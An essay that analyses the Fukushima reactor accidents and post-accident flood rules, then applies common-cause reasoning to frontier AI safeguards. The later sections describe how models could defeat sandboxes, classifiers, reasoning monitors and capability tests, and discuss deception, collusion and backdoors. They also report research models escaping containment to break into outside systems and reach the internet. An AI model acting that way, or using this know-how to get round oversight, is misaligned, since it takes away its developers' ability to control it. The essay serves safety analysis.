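Unit 1 lost its cooling first, partly because of a safety feature. Both of its isolation condensers were idle when the flood came, because the operators had just switched off the one they were using. They should have been able to restart it by opening one valve.

The circuit that detected broken pipes treated a loss of its DC supply as a break. When the flood cut that supply, the circuit signaled all four condenser valves to close. The valves take 20 to 30 seconds to close, so how far each one moved depended on how long its own motor still had power.

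The two valves inside the containment mattered most because nobody could reach them to open them by hand. After the accident, inspectors found the condenser's tank 65% full, down from the normal 80%. If the normal amount lasts eight hours, the missing water provided at most about an hour and a half of cooling. This suggests that the inner valves had closed most of the way.

After a pipe break, operators could expect to switch to another cooling system, but in the blackout they had none ready. To choose the safe position for a cooling system's isolation valve, a designer has to consider which other systems would fail at the same time.

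The operators had no indicator showing any of this, and at first they assumed that the condenser was working. When some DC power returned at about 18:00, lamps showed that the two outer valves were closed. The operators opened them at 18:18, heard steam and saw a plume. Seven minutes later they closed one again, for reasons that remain unclear. By about 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser had failed.

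The plant's emergency centre did not fully understand until 23:50 that the condenser was not running. Soon after 17:00, site superintendent Masao Yoshida had ordered preparations for other ways of injecting water, but his staff still thought the condenser was working. At 21:19 a gauge showed water 20 cm above the fuel, but the reading was probably false. TEPCO later estimated that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and that core damage had begun around 18:50.

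A diesel-driven fire pump was ready at 20:50 but could not push water into a reactor at high pressure. The operators asked for batteries to open the relief valves, but the emergency centre did not act on the request for several hours. By 02:45 the pressure had dropped anyway, perhaps because the vessel or a pipe had failed. Workers began injecting fresh water at 05:46 on 12 March, some 14 hours after the blackout.

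Venting took even longer. The operators had to work out from drawings which valves they could turn by hand, then send teams of two into a dark, radioactive building. One team finished its task, but another had to turn back. Workers found a compressor to open the large vent valve, and venting began at 14:30, when the containment was at almost twice its design pressure. Hydrogen exploded in the reactor building an hour later.

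### Units 2 and 3: cooling that ran for longer than planned

Unit 2 had also lost all power, but its operators had started a steam-driven pump just beforehand, and it kept running because its valves stayed open. The difference between Units 1 and 2 was therefore partly luck. The emergency centre believed Unit 2 was in greater danger until workers got a reading at about 22:00 showing 3.4 m of water above its fuel.

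Unit 3 still had DC power. Its operators started a steam-driven pump at about 16:00 and switched off unnecessary equipment to save the batteries. The pump ran for about 20 hours, until 11:36 the next morning, and a larger one started automatically an hour later. The operators sent only a little of the larger pump's flow to the reactor and returned the rest to the pool, so they didn't have to keep restarting it.

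By the evening of 12 March the operators had lost their water-level gauge and feared that the slowing turbine of the steam-driven pump would break and leak steam. At 02:45 on 13 March they shut the pump down, intending to lower the reactor pressure and use the diesel-driven fire pump. But the relief valves would not open and the steam-driven pump would not restart, probably because the batteries were exhausted.

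Yoshida learned of this only at 03:55, and he first thought the pump had stopped by itself because someone in the noisy emergency centre had misheard "manually" as "automatically". Workers then spent almost two hours collecting batteries from private cars and another hour connecting them. Water reached the reactor at 09:25. The National Research Council faults the operators for stopping a working system before they had a replacement, though it also doubts that the fire pump was strong enough for their plan.

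Unit 2's steam-driven pump stopped at about 13:30 on 14 March. Operators had known for days that they would need another source of water, and they had lined up the valves on the first evening. But the fire engines in use were at Units 1 and 3, and the seawater pit had no room for another hose. An explosion at Unit 3 that morning had also halted the work. The staff never managed to vent Unit 2's containment.

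The times below are measured from the loss of the last effective cooling. The times of core damage are estimates from simulations and are uncertain by hours.

| Unit | Time until core damage may have begun | Time until water injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3 hours | 14 hours |
| 2 | At least 4 hours | 6½ hours |
| 3 | Less than 2 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The improvised water reached each unit too late. A three-day wait did not help Unit 2 enough, because the staff still had to change from high-pressure to low-pressure cooling within a few hours and could not rehearse or finish the change beforehand.

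### Fukushima Daini: one surviving power line

All four reactors at Fukushima Daini were running when the earthquake struck. The flood disabled the seawater cooling of Units 1, 2 and 4, so those units lost their heat sink. The essential difference from Fukushima Daiichi was that one of Daini's four grid lines survived. Operators therefore had working instruments in the control rooms and could still use electric pumps to put water into the reactors.

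At Fukushima Daini, the staff needed to restore power to the seawater pumps, whose switchgear was wet, and replace damaged motors. TEPCO brought in motors, cable and mobile generators from elsewhere. About 200 people then laid some 9 km of temporary cable by hand in roughly a day, finishing late on 13 March. They had planned to connect Unit 2 first, but changed the order when pressure began to rise faster in Unit 1. The staff at Fukushima Daiichi did not have the readings they would have needed to make such a decision.

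| Unit at Fukushima Daini | Heat removal to the sea restored | Cold shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March, 01:24 | 14 March, 17:00 |
| 2 | 14 March, 07:13 | 14 March, 18:00 |
| 3 | Not lost | 12 March, 12:15 |
| 4 | 14 March, 15:42 | 15 March, 07:15 |

The repair took about three days. The reactors could go that long without it because operators kept adding water while the containments absorbed the heat. Fukushima Daini is good evidence that people can replace a heat sink with equipment from outside, but the plant never had a blackout. If it had lost its grid connection, the same 9 km of cable would have come two days too late for a reactor in the condition of Daiichi Unit 1.

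### Better barriers or portable equipment

After the accident, regulators had two main ways to prepare plants for worse floods. One was to recalculate the flood hazard with modern methods and protect each plant against the new estimate. The other was to assume that a plant had lost power and cooling, whatever the cause, and keep portable pumps and generators ready.

A permanent barrier works from the first hour without anyone having to act, but it depends on another estimate of the same hazard. Raising the design wave from 6 m to 15 m moves the cliff edge much further away but does not remove it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The US response to Fukushima* (2016) gives the example of a flood with a best estimate of 10 m, for which the designer must decide whether to protect against 10 m or, because of the uncertainty, 15 m.

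Portable equipment avoids that question to some extent, since a pump on a trailer is as useful after a fire as after a tsunami. The cable TEPCO had ready to link Unit 5 to Unit 6 shows how much such preparation can achieve. But portable equipment requires people, time and access. It would have had to reach Unit 1 and start pumping within about three hours, during a tsunami warning and with wreckage on the roads.

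Portable equipment is a backup in case the installed equipment fails, but it takes time to arrive, so the installed equipment has to last until then.

France's regulator ordered a "hardened safety core" at each plant, a set of installed backup equipment built to survive events beyond the design basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group whose view the Bulletin article presents, prefers this approach because the backup will be tougher than the plant it serves. Électricité de France also set up a rapid-response force to bring people and equipment to a damaged plant within 24 hours.

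### Japan's rules of 2013 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Since July 2013, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has required operators to protect each plant against a newly calculated tsunami and to prepare for that protection to fail. They must have mobile generators and pumps, longer-lasting batteries and, at boiling-water reactors, filtered vents. The rules apply to existing plants, so a utility cannot restart a reactor until the reactor complies.

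The rules also require a separate backup facility with its own control room, power supply and pumps, far enough from the reactor building that a single aircraft crash would not destroy both. The facility is meant mainly for responding to terrorist attacks, but much of it would also be useful after a flood. Because it takes years to build, the regulator allows a reactor to run for a limited period without one.

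TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the Sea of Japan is the clearest test of the rules because TEPCO also owns Fukushima Daiichi. The company raised the plant's sea defences to about 15 m above sea level, fitted watertight doors, and put generator vehicles and a reservoir on high ground. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that it also added filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions. Unit 6 restarted in the first half of 2026. By June, 15 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors were back in use.

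On 26 November 2026 TEPCO announced that it would revise the construction schedule for the late backup facilities at Units 6 and 7 after finding uneven concrete in some of the main structures. The start of Unit 7 will slip by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026), a Turkish news report. Unit 6 is legally running without its own facility. It has far more protection than Fukushima Daiichi had, but for now it lacks the layer that the designers made most independent of the rest.

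Off-site preparations are further behind. In November the national government reported to Niigata Prefecture on the commitments it had made before the restart. None of the 88 planned improvements to evacuation roads was complete, and work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, according to *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The plant is therefore operating before the fifth level of defence in depth, which limits the harm from a release, is complete.

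### FLEX and the American rule of 2019

The United States relied more on portable equipment. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of AC power and of normal access to the heat sink, affecting all reactors on the site together. The industry's answer was a programme called FLEX, which has three phases:

- At first, operators cool the reactor with installed equipment, such as steam-driven pumps and batteries.
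- They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant. There is one more set than there are reactors, and each main function has two connection points.
- For a longer emergency, trucks or aircraft bring heavier equipment from two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, starting within 24 hours.

FLEX would have corrected several of the failures at Fukushima Daiichi. Its planners assume that every reactor on the site is affected and that none can draw power from a neighbour. They also plan how to read essential instruments without the normal power supply. The first phase is the weak point because it depends on batteries and steam-driven pumps that a deep enough flood could disable.

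Critics objected most that the requirements for protecting the portable equipment were too weak. The Bulletin article says the equipment could be less robust than the plant itself. The article also notes that the NRC rejected its own task force's proposal to revise its whole framework for accidents beyond the design basis. NRC staff had conceded in 2013 that American rules might not have prevented the accident in Japan.

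The dispute reached the NRC's commissioners when the agency turned its order on portable equipment into a permanent rule. After the accident, the NRC had made plants recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards, and at many sites the new figures were higher than the design basis. The staff's draft rule would have required operators to protect the equipment against the new figures. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The final rule requires protection only against the hazards in the plant's original design basis.

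The majority of NRC commissioners argued that the agency was already addressing the higher hazards plant by plant and could order changes where the benefit justified the cost. Many operators had voluntarily protected their equipment against the new levels. Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier, with poorer science, although the NRC now had better figures.

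The dissenters had the stronger engineering argument. Equipment for a flood above the design basis is of little use if the operator has protected it only up to that level, because the same flood may destroy it. Case-by-case review can give the same protection, but this depends on how firmly successive officials apply it. Voluntary measures have a similar weakness, as TEPCO's history shows.

### The proposals of 2026

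The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under a May 2025 presidential order that directs it to focus on "credible, realistic risks". *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would formally define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. Draft guidance would sort events into the two groups mainly by how often they start. Designers could then use less cautious assumptions for the rarer group.

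The NRC proposal would not change the treatment of station blackouts, which a separate regulation covers. But it could let applicants exclude other events from consideration by showing that they are not credible. The definitions would bind only future applicants, though existing plants could adopt them. The agency expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

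Sorting events by frequency is reasonable when the frequencies are reliable, but for rare floods they may not be. TEPCO estimated in a 2006 trial analysis that waves above 10 m would occur at most once in 100,000 years, and a reviewer who accepted that number could have treated the flood as barely credible. The proposal would be safer if one uncertain estimate were not enough to exclude an event with very severe effects.

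Other NRC draft guidance would set the design hazard according to the consequences of failure, so that equipment whose loss matters more must withstand rarer events. The principle is sound, but the protection it requires depends on whether reviewers assess failures separately or together. Losing a single switchgear panel at Fukushima Daiichi would have been a nuisance, but the panels deserved strong protection because the same water could reach nearly all of them.

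In September the agency proposed further changes that would also cover existing plants, including a graded approach to earthquake design and a new procedure for imposing requirements on plants already in operation (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The new procedure may matter more for floods, because it affects how easily the NRC can act when new evidence raises the estimate of a hazard. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale 2026) reported in late October that the first major reactor rule the agency completed under the order covered the use of government test data.

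### Whether the new layers can fail together

A plant with a wall, watertight doors and portable pumps has three more layers of protection than Fukushima Daiichi had only if no single cause can disable more than one of them.

A single flood can disable all the spare pumps stored in one shed beside the reactor, just as it can disable all the generators in one basement. FLEX guidance allows operators to keep equipment below the flood level if they will have time to move it. That can work on a river, where operators may have days of warning. At Fukushima Daiichi, the official forecast issued at 14:49 was for a 3 m tsunami, raised to 6 m at 15:15. The warning of 10 m or more came at 15:30, about six minutes before the largest wave reached the plant.

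Relying on a single access route can cancel the benefit of having spare equipment. Suppose a plant has three portable generators, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 99.9%. If all three must use one road that has a 20% chance of being blocked, the chance of having a working generator drops to about 80%, and adding more generators barely improves it. Two storage sites on different roads, with equipment to clear debris, would help much more.

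The failure of one layer can also make another less likely to work. At Fukushima Daiichi, the explosion at Unit 1 wrecked cables that workers had prepared for restoring power, and the one at Unit 3 destroyed a fire engine and hoses. Filtered vents and hydrogen devices therefore protect the repair work as well as the public. The off-site emergency centre, 5 km from the plant, was meant for managing a release, but its ventilation had no filters, so staff had to leave on 14 March because of radiation.

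TEPCO's plans for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had a similar problem. The company had intended to put the plant's emergency centre in Unit 3, behind a seawall. In 2016 it found that an earthquake could liquefy the ground under the wall, and it moved the centre to Unit 5, on higher ground. Inspectors who checked the wall and the centre separately would have missed the connection. An earthquake that damages a plant may also prevent evacuation. The earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024 blocked roads and wrecked houses near another nuclear plant, leaving some residents with neither a way out nor a safe building to shelter in.

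Staff are the hardest resource to duplicate. At Fukushima Daiichi one emergency centre had to direct work at several damaged reactors, and the National Research Council found that its attention moved from Unit 1 to Unit 3 while the time to act at Unit 2 ran out. On 15 March about 650 people left for Fukushima Daini after an explosion, and roughly 70 stayed. An emergency exercise would be more useful if it blacked out every reactor on the site, blocked a road, switched off the control-room instruments, and measured how long the staff needed to get water into each core. A blackout at only one reactor would not reveal a shortage of staff.

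## Testing AI safeguards against capabilities beyond those expected

A nuclear operator can prepare for a flood above the design wave because it knows how high the design wave is. AI developers also rely on several layers of protection, but they have no figure like OP +6.1 m for where that protection ends. AI may or may not be similar enough to a nuclear plant for the comparison to hold, but a reviewer can still follow the same steps: state the limit, list the safeguards that depend on it, identify which of them would fail together above it, add a margin, and prepare for the limit to be wrong.

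### The capability envelope

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until the program does well on examples and tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Many work as agents, which use tools such as web browsers and programming software to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

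OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company behind ChatGPT released on 18 November 2026, describes four kinds of safeguard:

- Alignment is training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.
- Containment means running the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach.
- Blocking relies on classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous requests or actions and stop them.
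- Monitoring means checking what the model does, and any reasoning it writes down, so that staff can step in.

Developers can show that a safeguard works against the models they have tried it on and the abilities they have thought of. That range of abilities, called the capability envelope, is the counterpart of a plant's design basis. It has to account for the equipment around the model as well as the model itself. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one reason OpenAI gives for strict controls on research is that its researchers sometimes build larger systems than the public can use, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Developers can learn little about what such a system could do by testing a single agent.

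AI developers took the idea of layered protection partly from nuclear power. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommended defence in depth because it provides some margin against an event that defeats several defences at once. Their first example is a B-52 bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall and the break-up of the aircraft disabled three of them, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

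### How companies set capability thresholds

Frontier developers publish policies that require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

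OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet this definition. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and it tightened the controls then instead of waiting for confirmation. In 2008, by contrast, TEPCO left its plant unprotected against the higher wave while it waited for reviewers to settle the matter.

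Developers can find an ability only in a model that already has it, so the stricter rules for Critical models may start late unless earlier tests give some warning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind address this problem. Their policies call for tests that bring out a model's full abilities, typically during training, before release and afterwards. They also set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards are inadequate.

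Two of the companies have set numerical intervals between tests. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of further training. It also called for early-warning tests that would leave a safety buffer below each threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of other improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies. These intervals rely on abilities growing fairly steadily with computing power and time.

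OpenAI is revising its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than three months later, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023.

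A policy can also leave out some models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal duties, covers the company's released models. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

### Which safeguards depend on the same estimate

The next table covers AI safeguards, using the method applied earlier to Unit 2's cooling. Its entries are general, and a real review would need a separate entry for every component.

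| Safeguard | What it depends on | Ability that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Trainers can tell good behaviour from bad | Producing work that trainers misjudge |
| Sandbox | The model cannot find a flaw in it | Finding unknown software flaws |
| Classifiers | Dangerous actions look dangerous | Making a harmful action look ordinary |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model writes down the steps that matter | Solving hard problems without writing |
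| Human response | Staff have time to react | Finishing a harmful task within minutes |
| Capability tests | The model shows its full ability | Recognising a test and behaving differently |

No single ability appears in every row, so these safeguards are more diverse than generators that share a basement. But the tests in the last row affect all the other safeguards, because developers use the results to decide how strong those safeguards must be. If a model does worse in tests than it could, that one failure may lead its developers to make both its sandbox and its monitoring too weak.

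Underestimating a model has this effect even if the model did not hide its ability. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI was not monitoring that model, though monitoring might have caught the activity. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

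In July, containment and monitoring were not fully independent layers, because both relied on the same estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which is a sensible use of limited resources if the estimates are right. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, in models at least as capable as one called Sol. It estimated that this monitoring would take computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

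The August rule still required someone to judge whether a model was as capable as Sol. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of tools and everything its frontier models produced in research. A rule that covers every model requires more monitoring, but it still works when the company has misjudged how capable a model is.

Strong hacking ability is another possible common cause of failure. OpenAI now places three barriers around research models: a sandbox, a virtual machine that isolates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. All three depend on software and how staff have configured it. A model that meets the Critical definition can find flaws in many well-protected systems, so it might get through more than one barrier. The barriers may still slow the model down and give the monitors more chances to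 notice the attempt.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how many weaknesses different alignment techniques have in common. They were not aware of any earlier study devoted to the question. They examined seven techniques:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
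- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does some or all of the rating, using principles that people have written.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which researchers hope will end up better than its supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it.
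- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and those AIs then learn from the combined result.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them to change its behaviour.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but would not act in pursuit of goals.

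A failure mode, as Dung and Mai use the term, is a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven that might affect many techniques:

- Cost: the technique makes AI so expensive or so much less capable that developers will not use it.
- Capability growth: abilities become extreme, or increase in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in development, models begin to behave well only while this helps them avoid correction.
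- Collusion: AIs cooperate to undermine safeguards in which one AI checks another.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training has broad bad effects. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code, for example, also behaved badly in unrelated areas.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

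The table gives their verdicts. "Fails" means that the technique is vulnerable to the condition, and "holds" means that it is not.

| Technique | Cost | Capability growth | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| RLAIF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
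| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Capability growth defeats four of the seven techniques and may defeat a fifth. Bad generalisation is an even more common weakness, affecting every technique except Scientist AI. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows in the table, so a developer who uses one would gain little from adding the other, much as TEPCO would have gained little from another generator in the same basement. RLHF differs from them only in having no second AI to collude with.

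These three techniques are also the cheapest, because they fit into how companies already train models. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which RLHF and two other standard methods together failed to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The experiment is direct evidence that techniques can fail together, though only for one kind of fault.

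The column on capability growth combines two different events. According to the text, RLHF and debate fail when a model becomes too capable for people to judge its answers or follow its arguments, however gradually this happens. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fail mainly when one generation of models is far more capable than the last, because the older models can no longer supervise the newer ones. Slow growth might therefore defeat RLHF and debate but leave the other two working, while a sudden jump to abilities far above human level would threaten all four at once.

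The table and the prose differ in several places. According to the prose, capability growth is a failure mode for Scientist AI, because a system without goals might still develop them or help someone do harm, but the table marks this as unclear. For iterated amplification, the table lists "holds" for deception and collusion, but according to the prose, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. According to the discussion section, bad generalisation is not a problem for representation engineering, but the table and the detailed analysis both list it as one.

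These differences affect the paper's advice. Dung and Mai favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which they say have the fewest failure modes. But in their table, representation engineering has two, the same number as iterated amplification, and according to the paper's prose, iterated amplification has four. The differences have less effect on their other main proposal, which is to combine debate with representation engineering because generalisation is the only weakness they share in the table. Nobody has yet built debate into a frontier model, and the two methods may not be compatible.

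The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and highly uncertain. Their lists are not exhaustive, and a "fails" in the table does not show how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it. They considered only techniques that shape a model through training and design, and left out monitoring, containment and capability tests. The table therefore covers only the first of OpenAI's four kinds of safeguard. A similar table for the other three would be at least as useful, because developers rely on those when alignment fails.

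### What ten layers are worth

Dung and Mai use a calculation to show why shared weaknesses matter. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. In the second case, nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that the ten are independent up to a certain level of ability, and that there is a 5% chance of a model with an ability that defeats them all. The total, which has the same form as the common-cause formula for diesel generators, is:

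0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 5%

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% chance of the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Going from three layers to ten reduces the risk from 5.1% to 5.0%. Making one layer work against the new ability would reduce it far more. The risk would drop to about 0.5% if that layer failed 10% of the time, and to 2.5% if it failed half the time. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques with unusual failure modes, even over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as the rest.

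The 5% is invented, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Developers can estimate ordinary failure rates by running a safeguard thousands of times, but those runs don't test it against an ability that no model has yet.

### How quickly abilities have grown

AI abilities have recently grown so fast that old test results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a standard set of very hard mathematics problems, was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

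Progress was also fast on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

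Neither record proves that anyone was surprised, since a forecaster might have predicted the rise. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, compared capabilities with expectations more directly in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

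Being seven months ahead of the trend can matter a great deal if developers test safeguards at fixed intervals. Suppose a company tests them every six months, each time against the abilities it expects six months later. If a model with that lead arrives five months after a test, it has the abilities the company expected twelve months after that test. Those abilities are six months beyond anything the test covered, even though the company followed its schedule.

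Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about safeguards. None of these three measurements tested a safeguard, and a model that solves hard mathematics problems may be no better at escaping a sandbox. The measurements do show that developers should not treat the abilities of last year's models as a limit. A score close to 100% is also only a minimum estimate of ability, because the test has no harder problems, just as the inland edge of a tsunami's sand deposits is only a minimum estimate of how far the water reached.

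### Adding a margin to the tests

OpenAI continually uses groups of its strongest models to attack its own containment. The test is demanding, but it covers only the abilities of models that already exist. Japanese engineers had the same problem when they assumed that the largest recorded earthquake was the largest possible.

Testers can go further by giving the attacking model advantages it would not normally have, such as the sandbox's design documents, more time, additional agents, or help from human experts. If the safeguards withstand a current model with all this help, they have some margin against a better model without it. The margin is hard to express in months of progress, but a developer can at least compare it from one test to the next.

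A gradual series of such tests can also reveal a cliff edge. For example, attackers might get through in 1% of attempts without help, 2% with design documents, 4% with ten times as much time, and 70% with an expert's advice. The developer would then know that a moderate gain in expertise would defeat the safeguard, which testing only attackers without help would not have shown. If expert advice had raised the rate only to 8%, the developer would have more time to react as models improved.

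Giving testers more help of a familiar kind does not reveal an attack that nobody has thought of, just as TEPCO's 145 simulations could not show the effect of a fault outside its list. Developers can partly get around this by assuming that a safeguard has failed, without asking how. A Japanese study group did this in 2006 when it assumed that water had reached 1 m above the ground at each plant. AI developers can switch off one layer of safeguards and check whether the others detect or block a harmless test action.

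OpenAI designed its newer network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. This requirement is useful, but the power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi met a similar one, and it did not protect them from a common-cause failure. A developer also needs to test what happens when several safeguards fail together, beginning with those that share software, administrators or an estimate of the model's ability.

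### Safety cases before training

Engineers in some dangerous industries write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, would require them before deployment, when a company decides whether to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

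*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should check training data, fix tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Monitoring should reliably catch known types of misbehaviour, and developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

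OpenAI also proposes several checks on the people who write the case:

- A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time.
- The company prepares in advance to pause all the affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

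凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that responsibility for the case would count in the performance reviews of the executives in charge. Staff should also be able to trace where a company has used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade other models. Without this tracing, one faulty model could become a common cause of faults in several later ones.

The dissenting report and the plan for a pause would both have been useful at TEPCO, because nobody there had the job of arguing against the 5.7 m estimate and the company had not decided in advance what evidence would make it act. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model, and their veto helps only if they know what to look for. Monitoring for known types of misbehaviour leaves the other layers to catch unknown types. A safety case would be easier to challenge if it stated the highest capability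 its evidence covers and how far the new model might exceed it.

The November document adds a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage. Reviewers assess the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold release. The main safeguards change from stage to stage, as 日本時事新聞 describes.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
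| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The four kinds of safeguard are therefore never equally important. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using a model, it leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before then, reviewers should be confident that alignment is reliable enough to make up for the loss of containment, because a mistake about alignment would leave only the classifiers and monitoring.

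### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that was supposed to have none, and an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot. Although the environment's isolation had failed, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

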